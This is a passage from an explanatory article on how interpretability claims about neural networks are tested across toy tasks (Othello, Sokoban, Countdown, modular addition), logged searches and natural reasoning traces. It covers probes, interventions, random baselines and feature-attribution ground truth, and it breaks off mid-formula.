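# Testing interpretability claims in stages: toy symbolic tasks, logged search tasks and natural reasoning traces

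## What are the three stages, and what does each one trade away?

Interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by examining its insides. A neural network turns an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic. Researchers can record the numbers each layer produces, called activations, but they don't know in advance what the numbers represent, because training sets the arithmetic and no programmer assigns the numbers a meaning. Interpretability papers try to work out those meanings. One paper might claim that a pattern of activations represents the colour of a square on a game board, and another that a pattern tracks how likely a language model's answer is to be right.

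Checking a caption requires some independent knowledge of what was going on, which researchers look for in three settings. A toy symbolic task is a small rule-governed problem, such as a board game or modular arithmetic, whose true state a program can compute at every step. In a logged search task, the network solves a problem by trying and abandoning options, and a written record of the states it visited lets a solver label them. A natural trace is the free-form reasoning text that a language model writes while working toward an answer, and it has no state labels.

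Claims often pass through these settings in roughly that order, though no standard requires it. Different groups tend to do the work at each stage, using different networks and labels that are similar but not identical.

### One claim in three settings

Take the claim that a model "represents whether its current line of attack can still succeed".

In the puzzle game Sokoban the player pushes boxes onto target squares and cannot pull them. A box pushed into the wrong corner stays there, and the level is lost however well the player continues. For a small level, a program can try every continuation and mark each position as solvable or lost. A researcher can then ask whether a Sokoban-playing network's activations differ between the two groups. The marking gets expensive as levels grow, since Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) points out, which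 means that nobody knows an efficient method for solving it in general. Two-player games have the same difficulty. Some of the algorithms in *Othello is Solved* (2023) return the exact value of a position, meaning the result if both sides play perfectly, and others return only an upper or lower bound. (The Sokoban studies trained their classifiers to find the network's planned moves, not solvability, so this version of the test is one that researchers could run, not one that those papers report.)

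In Countdown, the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to hit a target. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, wrote out whole searches for Countdown solutions as text, including the mistakes, and trained a language model on them. Suppose the numbers are 2, 3 and 10, and the target is 32. If the model begins with 2 + 3 = 5, it has 5 and 10 left, which can make only 15, 5, 50 or 2, so it has to go back to reach 32. If it begins with 3 × 10 = 30, it can reach the target by adding 2. Reachability is whether the target can still be reached from the current state without going back. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, labeled every state in a small model's written searches for reachability. Board games played move by move also yield labels, but the record of moves doesn't show the options the network considered and dropped.

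Even exact labels can be wrong if the person supplying them makes a mistake. In one worked example with the numbers 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, Nwadike and colleagues wrongly give 6 × 75 = 450 as a move that puts the target out of reach. The target can still be reached, since 10 ÷ 10 = 1, 3 − 1 = 2, 50 ÷ 2 = 25, and 450 − 25 = 425. The error may be confined to the illustration. An advantage of puzzles like this is that readers can catch such errors by hand.

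When a language model works on a hard mathematics problem, steps such as trying a substitution or starting again can't be checked this way, because there is no list of legal moves to compare them with. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, asked nearly the same question of two openly available reasoning models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They cut each trace into steps, had the model continue several times from the partial text, and counted how often it reached the right answer. They counted a partial trace as recoverable if the success rate at that point, or at some later point in the same trace, exceeded one in ten.

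This label is a rough estimate. In the larger of the two collections, most points got eight continuations, and a model that succeeds from a given point one time in four will still fail all eight about a tenth of the time. The label's meaning has also changed. No solver can finish from an unreachable number state, whereas an unrecoverable trace is one from which that particular model mostly fails to finish, and a stronger model given the same partial trace might succeed.

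### Reading activations and changing them

At each token (a word or piece of a word) and each layer, a language model computes a list of activations, written as a vector *h*. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label from these vectors. The most common kind, the linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. It outputs one label, such as "still solvable", if the sum is above a threshold, and another, such as "lost", if it is below. The researcher collects activations and their known labels, fits the weights on part of the data, and tests the probe on the rest.

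*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) gives the usual argument for keeping the classifier simple. The study trained one linear probe for each of the 64 squares to choose among 13 possibilities (an empty square, or one of six pieces in two colours). The state of the board is not a linear function of the moves that the network receives as input, so a linear probe cannot work out the position itself. If the probe succeeds, the network must have computed the position from the moves. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) added a further safeguard by also training probes directly on the Sokoban board as the network receives it. If those probes had done as well as the probes on activations, the activation probes' success would not have been evidence about the network.

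An intervention is a change made to activations during a run to see how the output changes. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) edited the activations so that a probe would give a different reading, then counted how often the agent's next action changed to match. Steering is an intervention that adds a fixed vector, replacing the activations *h* with *h* + β*v*, where *v* is a direction and β sets the strength. To steer toward "still solvable", one might average the activations over solvable states, subtract the average over unsolvable ones, and add the difference while the model runs.

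Probes test representation claims, which hold that a network's activations carry a given piece of information in a given form. Interventions test causal claims, which hold that changing the representation changes the network's behaviour in the predicted way. A representation claim can be true when the corresponding causal claim is false, and the same gap occurs in human judgement. *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience*, a commentary on research methods, takes the case of someone judging a stranger's age. A visible cue may correlate well with the stranger's real age but poorly with the guess. For example, the stranger's hands may give his age away while the observer looks only at his hair, which he dyes. Covering his hands would then leave the guess unchanged, but letting the dye grow out would change it.

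Probing can show that a model's activations contain information, but not whether the model uses it. Nwadike and colleagues found that probes could read correctness from their small model's activations, but steering along the resulting directions brought no consistent improvement. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied larger models in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*. They trained a probe to predict whether an intermediate answer was correct, and used it to stop the reasoning early. This cut the text generated by 24% without loss of performance, and they concluded that such models encode correctness "yet fail to exploit it". The saving shows that someone with a probe can use the signal. Whether the model itself uses it in some other way is a causal question, which the stopping rule can't answer because it doesn't change the activations.

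A failed intervention is also hard to interpret. The network may not use the information, or the researcher may have intervened at the wrong layer, with the wrong strength, or along a straight line when the network represents the information in some other shape.

### What the researcher knows at each stage

Here, ground truth means an answer known independently of the interpretability method being tested. The term can mislead unless we say what the answer is about, and there are three possibilities.

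The small Countdown puzzle involves facts about the task, the search and the network. One fact about the task is that 5 and 10 cannot make 32. One fact about the search is that the model wrote 2 + 3 = 5 and later returned to the start. A fact about the network might be that the model went back because certain activations registered a dead end, but the first two facts don't establish this. The model may have only learned from its training text that searches with a small first result tend to turn back, in which case it would have behaved identically on this puzzle without registering a dead end.

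| Stage | True state of the task | States the search visited | Mechanism inside the network | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy symbolic task | Computable from the rules, if the problem is small enough | Hidden: only the moves played are visible | Unknown, unless researchers planted it | Low: one narrow task, often a small network trained for it alone |
| Logged search task | Computable for each recorded state | Written down in a fixed format | Unknown, unless researchers planted it | Low to middling: reasoning in steps with backtracking, but in a prescribed notation |
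| Natural trace | Final answer often checkable; intermediate states have no exact labels | Only what the text happens to mention | Unknown, unless researchers planted it | High: the kind of text that people actually get from the model |

The mechanism column has the same entry for all three stages. Researchers can know the rules of Sokoban perfectly without knowing how a network plays it, and they can have a full log of a search without knowing what computation produced it. To fill that column, they must use a planted mechanism, which is a computation or behaviour they built or trained into the network so that they would know it in advance. They can do this at any stage, but always with some loss of realism.

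So moving down the table gives up knowledge of the task and gains realism. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) describes the same trade-off in a neighbouring field, feature attribution, which scores how much each input mattered to a prediction (for example, how much income counted in refusing a loan). Computing the correct scores requires the exact probability distribution behind the data, which nobody has for real datasets. Liu and colleagues therefore generated artificial datasets from distributions they had chosen, and noted as a limitation that "there is a trade-off between data realism and ground truth availability".

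They were writing about tables of numbers, so applying the sentence to language models is an extrapolation, though I think most people who have tried to label a reasoning trace would accept it. Their paper also follows earlier work in separating explanations that are "true to the model" from explanations that are "true to the data". Someone who was refused a loan wants the first kind, an account of what this model did. A biologist studying which RNA sequences govern the response to a drug wants the second, because the model is only a means of learning about the world. The two kinds differ when inputs are correlated, since a method of the second kind may credit a feature that the model never uses.

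The table also shows that the trade-off is uneven. Moving from the board game to the logged puzzle gives up almost no knowledge of the task and adds a record of the search. However, researchers had to train the model to write its search in a notation that a solver can parse, which a model doesn't do without such training.

### What "realistic" means

Psychologists have argued about artificial experiments for most of a century, and three of their terms are useful here. Internal validity is the degree to which a study shows that, in the conditions studied, the outcome changed because of what the researcher changed and not because of something else that varied with it. External validity, in its usual sense, is whether a result generalises to other people, tasks and situations (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020, *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*). Ecological validity is narrower,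 and is how far a finding holds in the particular conditions one cares about, which for this subject usually means language models reasoning in ordinary use.

*Assessing the ecological validity of soundscape reproduction in different laboratory settings* quotes a textbook definition of ecological validity that emphasizes how similar the research conditions are to the natural setting. Similarity is a reason to expect a finding to carry over, but it doesn't guarantee that, and a finding from a very different setting may still carry over.

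Egon Brunswik, the psychologist who coined the term "ecological validity", used it in a third sense, for the correlation between a cue that reaches the senses and a fact about the world, such as between wrinkled hands and age. In that original sense, a probe's accuracy comes fairly close to being a measure of ecological validity. Holleman and colleagues trace the modern sense to a confusion with representative design, Brunswik's idea that experimenters should sample their tasks and situations from the target environment as carefully as they sample their subjects from a population. *Keep it real* recounts his complaint that experimenters who reduce the world to a few hand-picked variables often fail to isolate the ones they want and force unnatural relations among them.

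By that standard, Countdown is a poor stand-in for reasoning in general. Researchers picked it because its states are easy to label, rather than drawing it at random from the problems people bring to language models. But Holleman and colleagues also object to calling a study "ecologically invalid" without further explanation, and they want the researcher to name the context of interest. A strange laboratory room is the right place to study how children behave in strange surroundings, but a poor place to learn how they behave at home. Likewise, a number puzzle is a good setting for testing whether a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) *can* carry a reachability signal.

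### Why the artificial case usually comes first

Much of the reason is the amount of compute required. Nwadike and colleagues trained a model with 3 million parameters. They varied the text position, network component, kind of direction and strength of their interventions, and the model had to generate new answers for every combination. They argue that with a few billion parameters, dense probing and steering of this sort can take too much compute to be practical. A small model may therefore be a practical place to find a counterexample to a sweeping claim, such as the claim that any direction that predicts correctness can also be used to improve it. Such a counterexample would still leave open whether some larger model has a direction that works.

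Synthetic data can also expose a method's weaknesses with little effort. Liu and colleagues varied the correlation between input features and found that the score of LIME, a popular attribution method, fell by up to about 90% when the features were almost perfectly correlated. In a real dataset the correlations are fixed, so this kind of weakness can go unnoticed. They advised developing methods on synthetic data before running human trials on real data, which corresponds to two of the three stages, though in another field.

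Artificial settings also let researchers measure how often a method gives false positives. One way is to run a probe where there is nothing to find. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), which looked for the board inside a network that plays Othello, used a probe on a network with random weights as one of its baselines. That check works on any network, but removing a misleading cue from the data is much easier when the researcher generates the data. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes a case where such a cue remained. Researchers who want to know whether a model reasons differently in deduction, induction and abduction (inference to the best explanation) commonly take each type from a different benchmark. The type of reasoning then varies exactly with the source of the questions, so a probe can score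 highly by detecting their layout. The model in that study answered 86% of the questions correctly, but the mode of reasoning in its traces matched the assigned type only 42.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. Using standard benchmarks made the study more realistic but did not improve its internal validity.

With natural traces, the best available defence is to test rival explanations one at a time. Subhnil and colleagues compared their probe for final-answer correctness with a classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model wrote sentences about checking or backtracking. The probe scored 0.81 and the text classifier 0.77 or 0.78, depending on the model (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), so most of what the probe could predict was available from the wording. This kind of comparison tests only the explanations that someone thought of,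 whereas a researcher who writes the data generator can give both classes the same wording.

Training data may also explain some probe results. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that linear probes can predict the outcome from the first few tokens of reasoning, even when problem difficulty is balanced, and concludes that models "internally track their own progress". But a model that had seen a problem during training might also show an early signal of success without tracking its progress, and balancing difficulty does not rule this out. Nwadike and colleagues raise the same concern about the study by Zhang and colleagues, because one of its public problem sets predates the models tested. They instead train a model from scratch, so that they know everything it has seen. The tradeoff is that the model is trained only on searches for Countdown solutions,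 all generated by one program with its own patterns.

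## How is a claim about a network tested in a toy world?

The best-known test of this kind uses the board game Othello. Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Discs never leave the board, but they can change colour many times. To tell which moves are legal, one must therefore know who holds each square, which a list of the moves so far does not show directly.

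Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer, which they named Othello-GPT, on such lists. They asked whether it had learned to represent the board or had only memorised "surface statistics", meaning a long list of correlations between moves.

### Training on moves alone

Li and colleagues gave each of the 60 squares open to play its own token (the four centre squares start with discs on them), so a game became a sequence of at most 60 tokens. The input did not include the rules, the board, or the fact that C4 lies next to B4. The network had eight layers, with 512 activations per token at each layer, and was trained only to predict the next move. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from championship games, drawn from a collection of about 140,000. Random games suit the experimenter better because neither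 player is trying to win, so the right prediction is just the set of legal moves, which a program can compute.

On games kept out of training, the network's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time after training on random games and 5.17% of the time after training on championship games. The rate for an untrained copy was 93.29%.

A low error rate could still come from memory. To test this, Li and colleagues retrained the network on 20 million games that never began with C5, one of Othello's four possible opening moves, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. The network's error rate on games that did begin with C5 was 0.02%, which rules out plain recall of the input. The network may still have seen some of the same boards in training, because, as the researchers point out in a footnote, different sequences of moves can lead to the same board.

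Checking only the top choice is fairly lenient. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) adds up the probability that Othello-GPT gives to all illegal moves. This total stays low for most of the game but climbs to 7.1% by move 58.

### Reading the board

A short program can replay any game and label each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty after every move. These labels are ground truth about the task. Researchers then tested whether probes could recover them from the network's activations.

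A linear probe for square *s* has a vector of 512 weights, *w*(*s*,*c*), for each label *c*, and turns the weighted sums of the activations *h* into probabilities:

P(square *s* has label *c*) = exp(*w*(*s*,*c*) · *h*) / Σ exp(*w*(*s*,*c′*) · *h*)

where the sum runs over the three labels *c′*. With 64 squares and three labels there are 192 such vectors, and each one is a direction in the space of activations. The non-linear probe inserts one more layer: it computes *W*₁ ReLU(*W*₂*h*), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and so can combine activations in ways that a weighted sum can't.

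The table gives the share of squares that each probe got wrong, at whichever layer it did best.

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Non-linear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

Always answering "empty" would be wrong for about 53% of squares. Probes on the untrained network do better than that because even random weights preserve some information about the input moves. The comparison between columns is more informative. Training the network helped the linear probe only a little but helped the non-linear probe a great deal. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board non-linearly.

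As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the usual worry about non-linear probes applies here: the probe, rather than the network, may have computed the board. The results in the untrained column address the simplest version of this objection. The untrained network's activations also carried traces of the moves, yet the same probe still got a quarter of the squares wrong, so it could not have worked out the board from just any record of the game. However, the trained network might do part of the computation and the probe the rest. More probing wouldn't settle this, and Li and colleagues turned to interventions.

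### Editing the board

Take a partial game in which square E6 holds a white disc. The researcher picks a different board, identical except that E6 is black, and computes which moves would be legal there. The network then runs on the original moves. Partway through, the researcher changes the activations at the last move by repeated small steps:

*h* ← *h* − α ∂*L*/∂*h*

Here *L* measures how far the probe's output is from the altered board, and α is the step size. The researcher keeps the probe's weights fixed and adjusts the activations, the reverse of training a probe, until the probe classifies E6 as black. The run then continues, and the researcher checks which moves the network predicts.

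One edit was not enough, because later layers also draw on activations from earlier moves, which still carry the original board. In one case Li and colleagues show, the disc had already reverted to its old colour in the layer after the edit. They therefore repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth to the last, starting at the fourth because that gave the best results.

To score a case, they counted the *N* legal moves on the altered board and took the network's *N* most probable moves. The error is the number of illegal moves in the network's list plus the number of legal moves missing from it. Suppose C4, D3 and F5 are legal and the network's top three are C4, D3 and G6. The list wrongly includes G6 and omits F5, so the case has two errors. Errors always come in pairs because both lists have *N* moves, so each illegal move in the network's list takes the place of a legal one.

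Li and colleagues ran 1,000 "natural" cases, where legal play could have produced the altered board, and 1,000 "unnatural" cases, where no legal game could. The network averaged 0.12 errors per natural case and 0.06 per unnatural one. Without any edit, its predictions would have averaged 2.68 and 2.59 errors against the same altered boards. Errors come in pairs, so an average of 0.12 means that at least 940 of the 1,000 natural cases had none.

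The unnatural boards, which cannot arise in play, are the harder test. With a board that could arise, an edit might push the activations toward a position resembling some in the training data, and the network might then output the moves that usually follow. The training data has no such positions for an unnatural board, so the network's success there suggests that it computes legal moves from the squares it represents, even in combinations absent from its training data.

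Li and colleagues also used the edits to test which squares matter for a given move. They changed each square in turn and recorded how much the probability of the move fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares with large effects were nearly always the ones that made the move legal. Many other squares also mattered in the network trained on championship games, as one would expect if it had learned some strategy.

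### The wrong label

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg showed that the network represents the board linearly, about a year after the claim that it did so non-linearly. They used the same trained network and changed only the labels, marking each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. A black disc is therefore "mine" when black moves next and "yours" when white does. Linear probes then read the board with up to 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% for black and white labels.

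The relabelling matters because no weighted sum of ownership and turn can separate black discs from white ones. Let *u* be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *v* be 1 if black moves next and −1 if white does. The disc is black when *u* and *v* are equal, and white when they differ. Suppose a weighted sum *au* + *bv* + *c* were positive for black and negative for white. Black discs occur at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and adding the sums for those two cases gives 2*c*, so *c* must be positive. White discs occur at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and adding those sums also gives 2*c*, so *c* must be negative. Since *c* can't be both, no such weights exist. A network can therefore represent ownership and turn linearly while a linear probe for colour fails, and a non-linear probe succeeds because it can combine the two.

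The size of the failure fits this account. A probe can easily tell whether a square is empty, since a square stays occupied once someone plays there. About 46% of squares are empty in an average position, so a probe that identified all of those and guessed the colour of the rest would be right 73% of the time. Linear probes for black and white achieved close to that, at 75%, so they apparently extracted which squares were occupied but very little about colour.

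Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, made a stricter comparison. Garg trained predictors that never saw the network's activations, only a summary of the moves: whether anyone had played on the square, which player, and how long ago. The summary left out all flips. These predictors still got 80% of squares right, which Garg calls the floor. A probe's score can then be given as the share of the remaining distance it covers:

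(probe accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the best possible score given the full input. In Othello it is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. Garg's non-linear probe for black and white scored 0.89 against a floor of 0.80, so despite its high raw accuracy it covered only (0.89 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 45% of the distance from floor to ceiling. The linear probe for black and white scored 0.74, below the floor. For "mine" and "theirs" the floor was about the same, and the linear probe covered 92% of the distance.

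The floor depends on what the summary includes, and including rough guesses about flips would raise it. Garg also used fewer training positions than the original study, so the probe scores are somewhat low. But a toy world at least makes this test possible. When Garg applied it to probes that read a city's location from a language model's activations, he had no way to estimate the ceiling, because a city's name does not determine its location without outside knowledge.

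The new labels also made edits simpler. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations at every layer, without repeated small steps. Flipping discs this way gave an average error of 0.10, compared with 0.12 for the older method and 2.72 with no edit. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction gave an average error of 0.02.

I think the most useful lesson of the Othello work is that correct labels for a task need not match the variables the network uses. Every label in the original study correctly recorded which discs were black, and the linear probe still failed. A researcher who stopped there would have drawn a false conclusion about the form of the representation. In Othello the better label is easy to see in hindsight, since the rules are the same for both players. It's much less clear what the alternative labels would be for a language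 model's representation of whether an argument is going well.

Later work also refined the "mine" and "yours" description. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, found that the 192 directions are not independent. They trained a probe that scores each pairing of square and label by combining a short vector for the square with one for the label, of which there are three. The probe reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 weights, compared with 98,304 for the separate linear probes, and they could recover the separate directions from it.

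Lee and colleagues also edited several squares at once and got errors near zero. They tried every combination of ten strengths for each test case, so the result shows that a suitable edit exists but is weaker evidence about how well a strength chosen in advance would work. The account of the representation's form has changed twice, but the causal claim that editing the represented board changes the predicted moves has held up each time.

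### Swapping activations between two runs

All of these edits use a probe to determine how to change the activations, and they may produce activations unlike any the network would compute on its own. An interchange intervention instead takes the replacement activations from another run. The researcher runs the network on a source input *s* and records the activations at one place. The researcher then runs the network on a base input *b*, replaces the activations at the same place with the recorded ones, and lets the run finish.

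To make a prediction, one needs a proposed algorithm *A*, with some intermediate variable *V* that the activations *h* supposedly hold. If *M* is the network, the claim is that

*M*[*h* ← *h*(*s*)](*b*) = *A*[*V* ← *V*(*s*)](*b*)

The left side is what the network outputs on *b* with the activations from *s*. The right side is the counterfactual answer, which is what the algorithm would output on *b* if *V* had the value it takes on *s*. The usual score is the fraction of input pairs on which the two sides agree.

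Here is a case small enough to do by hand. A network receives three numbers *x*, *y* and *z* and outputs their sum. A researcher proposes that it first computes *x* + *y* and then adds *z*. Suppose that, unknown to the researcher, the network has three internal units:

- *h*₁ = *x* + *y*
- *h*₂ = *z*
- *h*₃ = *x* + *y*

and that its output is *h*₁ + *h*₂, so nothing reads *h*₃.

Suppose the base input is (2, 3, 4), with output 9, and the source input is (5, 1, 7), with output 13. On the source, *h*₁ is 6. Pasting this value into the base run gives 6 + 4 = 10. The proposed algorithm, with *x* + *y* set to 6 and *z* left at 4, also gives 10, so the claim passes for *h*₁. The output would have been 5 + 3 + 4 = 12 if the unit had held only *x*, with *y* added later, and 13 if it had held the whole sum.

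The same swap with *h*₃ leaves the output at 9, even though *h*₃ is also 6 on the source. A linear probe would recover *x* + *y* perfectly from either unit, so only the swap shows that the output depends on just one of them.

Some pairs cannot show whether *h*₁ does anything. With a source of (1, 4, 7), *x* + *y* is 5, the same as on the base, so the output stays at 9 either way. A researcher who can compute the counterfactual answers can leave such pairs out. Lee and colleagues took the same precaution with their edits, using only altered boards whose legal moves differed from those of the original.

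In Othello, pasting in a whole activation vector would bring over the entire board of the other game and whatever else the vector holds. To move a single feature, one can copy only the part that lies along its direction. If *w* is that direction, scaled to length 1, the new activations are

*h′* = *h*(*b*) + *w* (*w* · (*h*(*s*) − *h*(*b*)))

This kind of swap depends on having the right direction, so it can fail for the same reason the linear probes for black and white did.

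### Networks with nothing to find

Anything that a method finds in an untrained network must come from the input, the architecture or the method itself. The Othello papers report different accuracies for probes on untrained networks. Li and colleagues' linear probes got 71 to 73% of squares right, while Nanda and colleagues report 34 to 37%. The second baseline is probably too weak, because always answering "empty" would score higher. The conclusion still holds, since the probe on the trained network scored 99.6%, far above both baselines. But a probe that scored 75% would be only slightly above Li and colleagues' baseline, even though it would be about twice Nanda and colleagues'.

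*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes turning this comparison into a formal statistical test. The null hypothesis is that a network with random weights, analysed by the same method, would give a result as strong as the trained network's. When applied to probing, the test removed some false discoveries and made standard effects substantially smaller.

Other interpretability methods need the same check. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary, in the hope that each item will correspond to something a person can understand. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to trained networks and to networks with random weights, and found that several common quality metrics do not always clearly separate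 the two. The paper suggests that the autoencoder may pick up structure that is already in the input text and that random weights mostly preserve, or that the random network may add to that structure. A good score on such a metric is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary describes something the network learned.

A claim that two representations match also needs a random baseline. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained one network on both ordinary Othello and a copy of the game with the names of the squares scrambled. They compared the probe directions for the two games by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones. The raw similarity was 0.03, and it rose to 0.98 after they rotated one set of directions to fit the other as closely as possible. But the same fitting procedure gave 0.68 on randomly shuffled directions, because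 512 dimensions leave a lot of room to find a good rotation. The evidence for a shared board is therefore the difference between 0.68 and 0.98.

A different control keeps the trained network and replaces the labels. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed it in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels, which it can do only by memorising which label goes with each word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. If a probe does nearly as well on the random labels, it has enough capacity to learn a task by itself, so its success on the real ones is weak evidence about the network.

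Othello would need a harder version of this control, because it has only 60 moves and a linear probe with 512 weights per label could probably memorise a random label for each. One could instead assign the labels to pairs of consecutive moves, of which there are up to 3,540.

### How far the result reaches

The Othello result holds well beyond the original network, so long as the game stays similar. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral. With the full set of random games, each model made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. Because probes can pick up spurious correlations, Yuan and Søgaard compared the models' representations directly by learning a mapping from one model's activations to another's. They report up to 99% accuracy, even when they learned the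 mapping without paired examples, and regard this as stronger evidence than the earlier probes that the models represent the board. I'm less sure, since the models might agree because they all received the same kind of move sequences.

In one of Chawla and colleagues' variants of Othello, a move removes trapped discs instead of flipping them. Linear probes could still classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty". In a network trained on both games, the directions found for ordinary Othello could edit the network's representation of the variant's board nearly as well as the variant's own directions.

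Changing the training data has a larger effect than either of these. As Cao and colleagues recount, Vafa and colleagues found that the version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games does not treat the same board as the same state. It would predict a move after one opening but reject it after another opening that led to the same position. When they replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced were invalid. The version trained on random games did not have this problem. The two networks have the same architecture and play the same game, so anyone claiming that "Othello-GPT represents the board" needs to name the training data.

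Even in the version trained on random games, the network's board representation does not fully explain its predicted moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual view that the network first updates the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues checked this order by comparing the earliest layer at which their probes read the whole board correctly with the earliest at which the network's predicted moves were all correct. From about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common toward the end. They suggest that simpler cues may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal. Yet editing the board representation late in the game still changed the predictions as intended, with an average error of 0.11, compared with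 1.99 for no edit. The network evidently uses its board representation at that stage, but it may also have another way to predict moves, which a successful edit does not rule out.

Each additional variable needs its own test. Cao and colleagues fed Othello-GPT illegal moves and trained linear probes to detect them. The probes could distinguish legal from illegal moves, as well as three kinds of illegal move, such as playing on an occupied square. The activations therefore contain information about legality, but Cao and colleagues leave to future work whether changing that information would change the network's behavior.

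Othello may also be unusually well suited to finding this kind of representation. The moves determine the board exactly, and a network trained on random games has little to learn except which moves are legal. Ordinary text seldom depends as completely on a single hidden state that a program can compute. Li and colleagues left natural language to later work, and suggested starting with language models whose training data included game transcripts.

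## Does knowing the task tell us how the network does it?

The board labels in the Othello studies are facts about the game, so they don't show how the network arrives at its moves. Feature attribution researchers have faced the same problem, because they often score their methods against facts about the data.

In such a test, a researcher writes a formula that turns input features into labels, trains a model to predict the labels, and compares the attribution method's score for each feature with the formula. Suppose the formula is *y* = 2*x*₁, and a second feature, *x*₂, equals *x*₁ throughout the data. A model that computes 2*x*₂ gets every label right. An attribution method that correctly credits *x*₂ would score badly, because the formula contains only *x*₁.

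When the two sets of scores disagree, the researcher can't tell whether the explanation is wrong or the model has learned something other than the formula. Akhavan Rahnama (2023) calls this the blame problem in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*. It also arises when no feature is duplicated. One benchmark uses clustered data, with the features that matter in each cluster specified in advance. For one cluster, the specified scores give the horizontal feature no importance, but the trained model's nearest boundary uses that feature to separate the cluster from its neighbours.

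One remedy is to test an explanation method on a model simple enough to read directly. In logistic regression, the log-odds of a prediction are a weighted sum of the features, so each feature contributes its weight times its value. With weights 2 and −1 and inputs 3 and 4, the contributions are 6 and −4. These contributions are ground truth about the model. Akhavan Rahnama considers this the most principled available approach, but warns that a method may explain logistic regression well and still fail on the complicated models it was designed for.

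Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, get their ground truth by intervening on the input of a trained model. They build on a set of artificial bird pictures in which a program can remove the beak or the wings. The importance of a part is the drop in the model's output when it is missing:

*g* = *f*(whole bird) − *f*(bird without the part)

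The training pictures include birds with missing parts, so the edited pictures resemble ones from training. One of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' models, which classifies bird outlines converted into time series, scored only 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They argue that this doesn't invalidate the test, and they are right, because even a poor classifier responds in some definite way when the wings are removed.

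But knowing this response still doesn't give us the mechanism. If a model can recognise a species from either its beak or its wings, removing only one of them changes nothing, so both get a score of zero. Even when the scores identify the wings as important, they don't show what the network does with them.

### Adding around a circle

Modular addition shows that we can understand a task completely and still know little about how a network performs it. Adding modulo *p* means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by *p*. Clocks work modulo 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

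In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs and then got nearly all the others right. The researchers worked out from its weights and activations how it computed the answers.

In their account, the network first places each number *a* on a circle at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/*p* and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. With *p* = 12 and *k* = 1, the numbers are spaced 30° apart, like the hours on a clock face, but they run anticlockwise starting from the right. The network stores each angle as its cosine and sine.

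It then combines the two inputs using the trigonometric identities

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

To compute 10 + 3 modulo 12, we start with 10 at 300°, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.87, and 3 at 90°, with cosine 0 and sine 1. The first identity gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, and the second gives −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The angle with cosine 0.87 and sine 0.5 is 30°, the position of the number 1.

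Finally, the network gives each possible answer *c* the score

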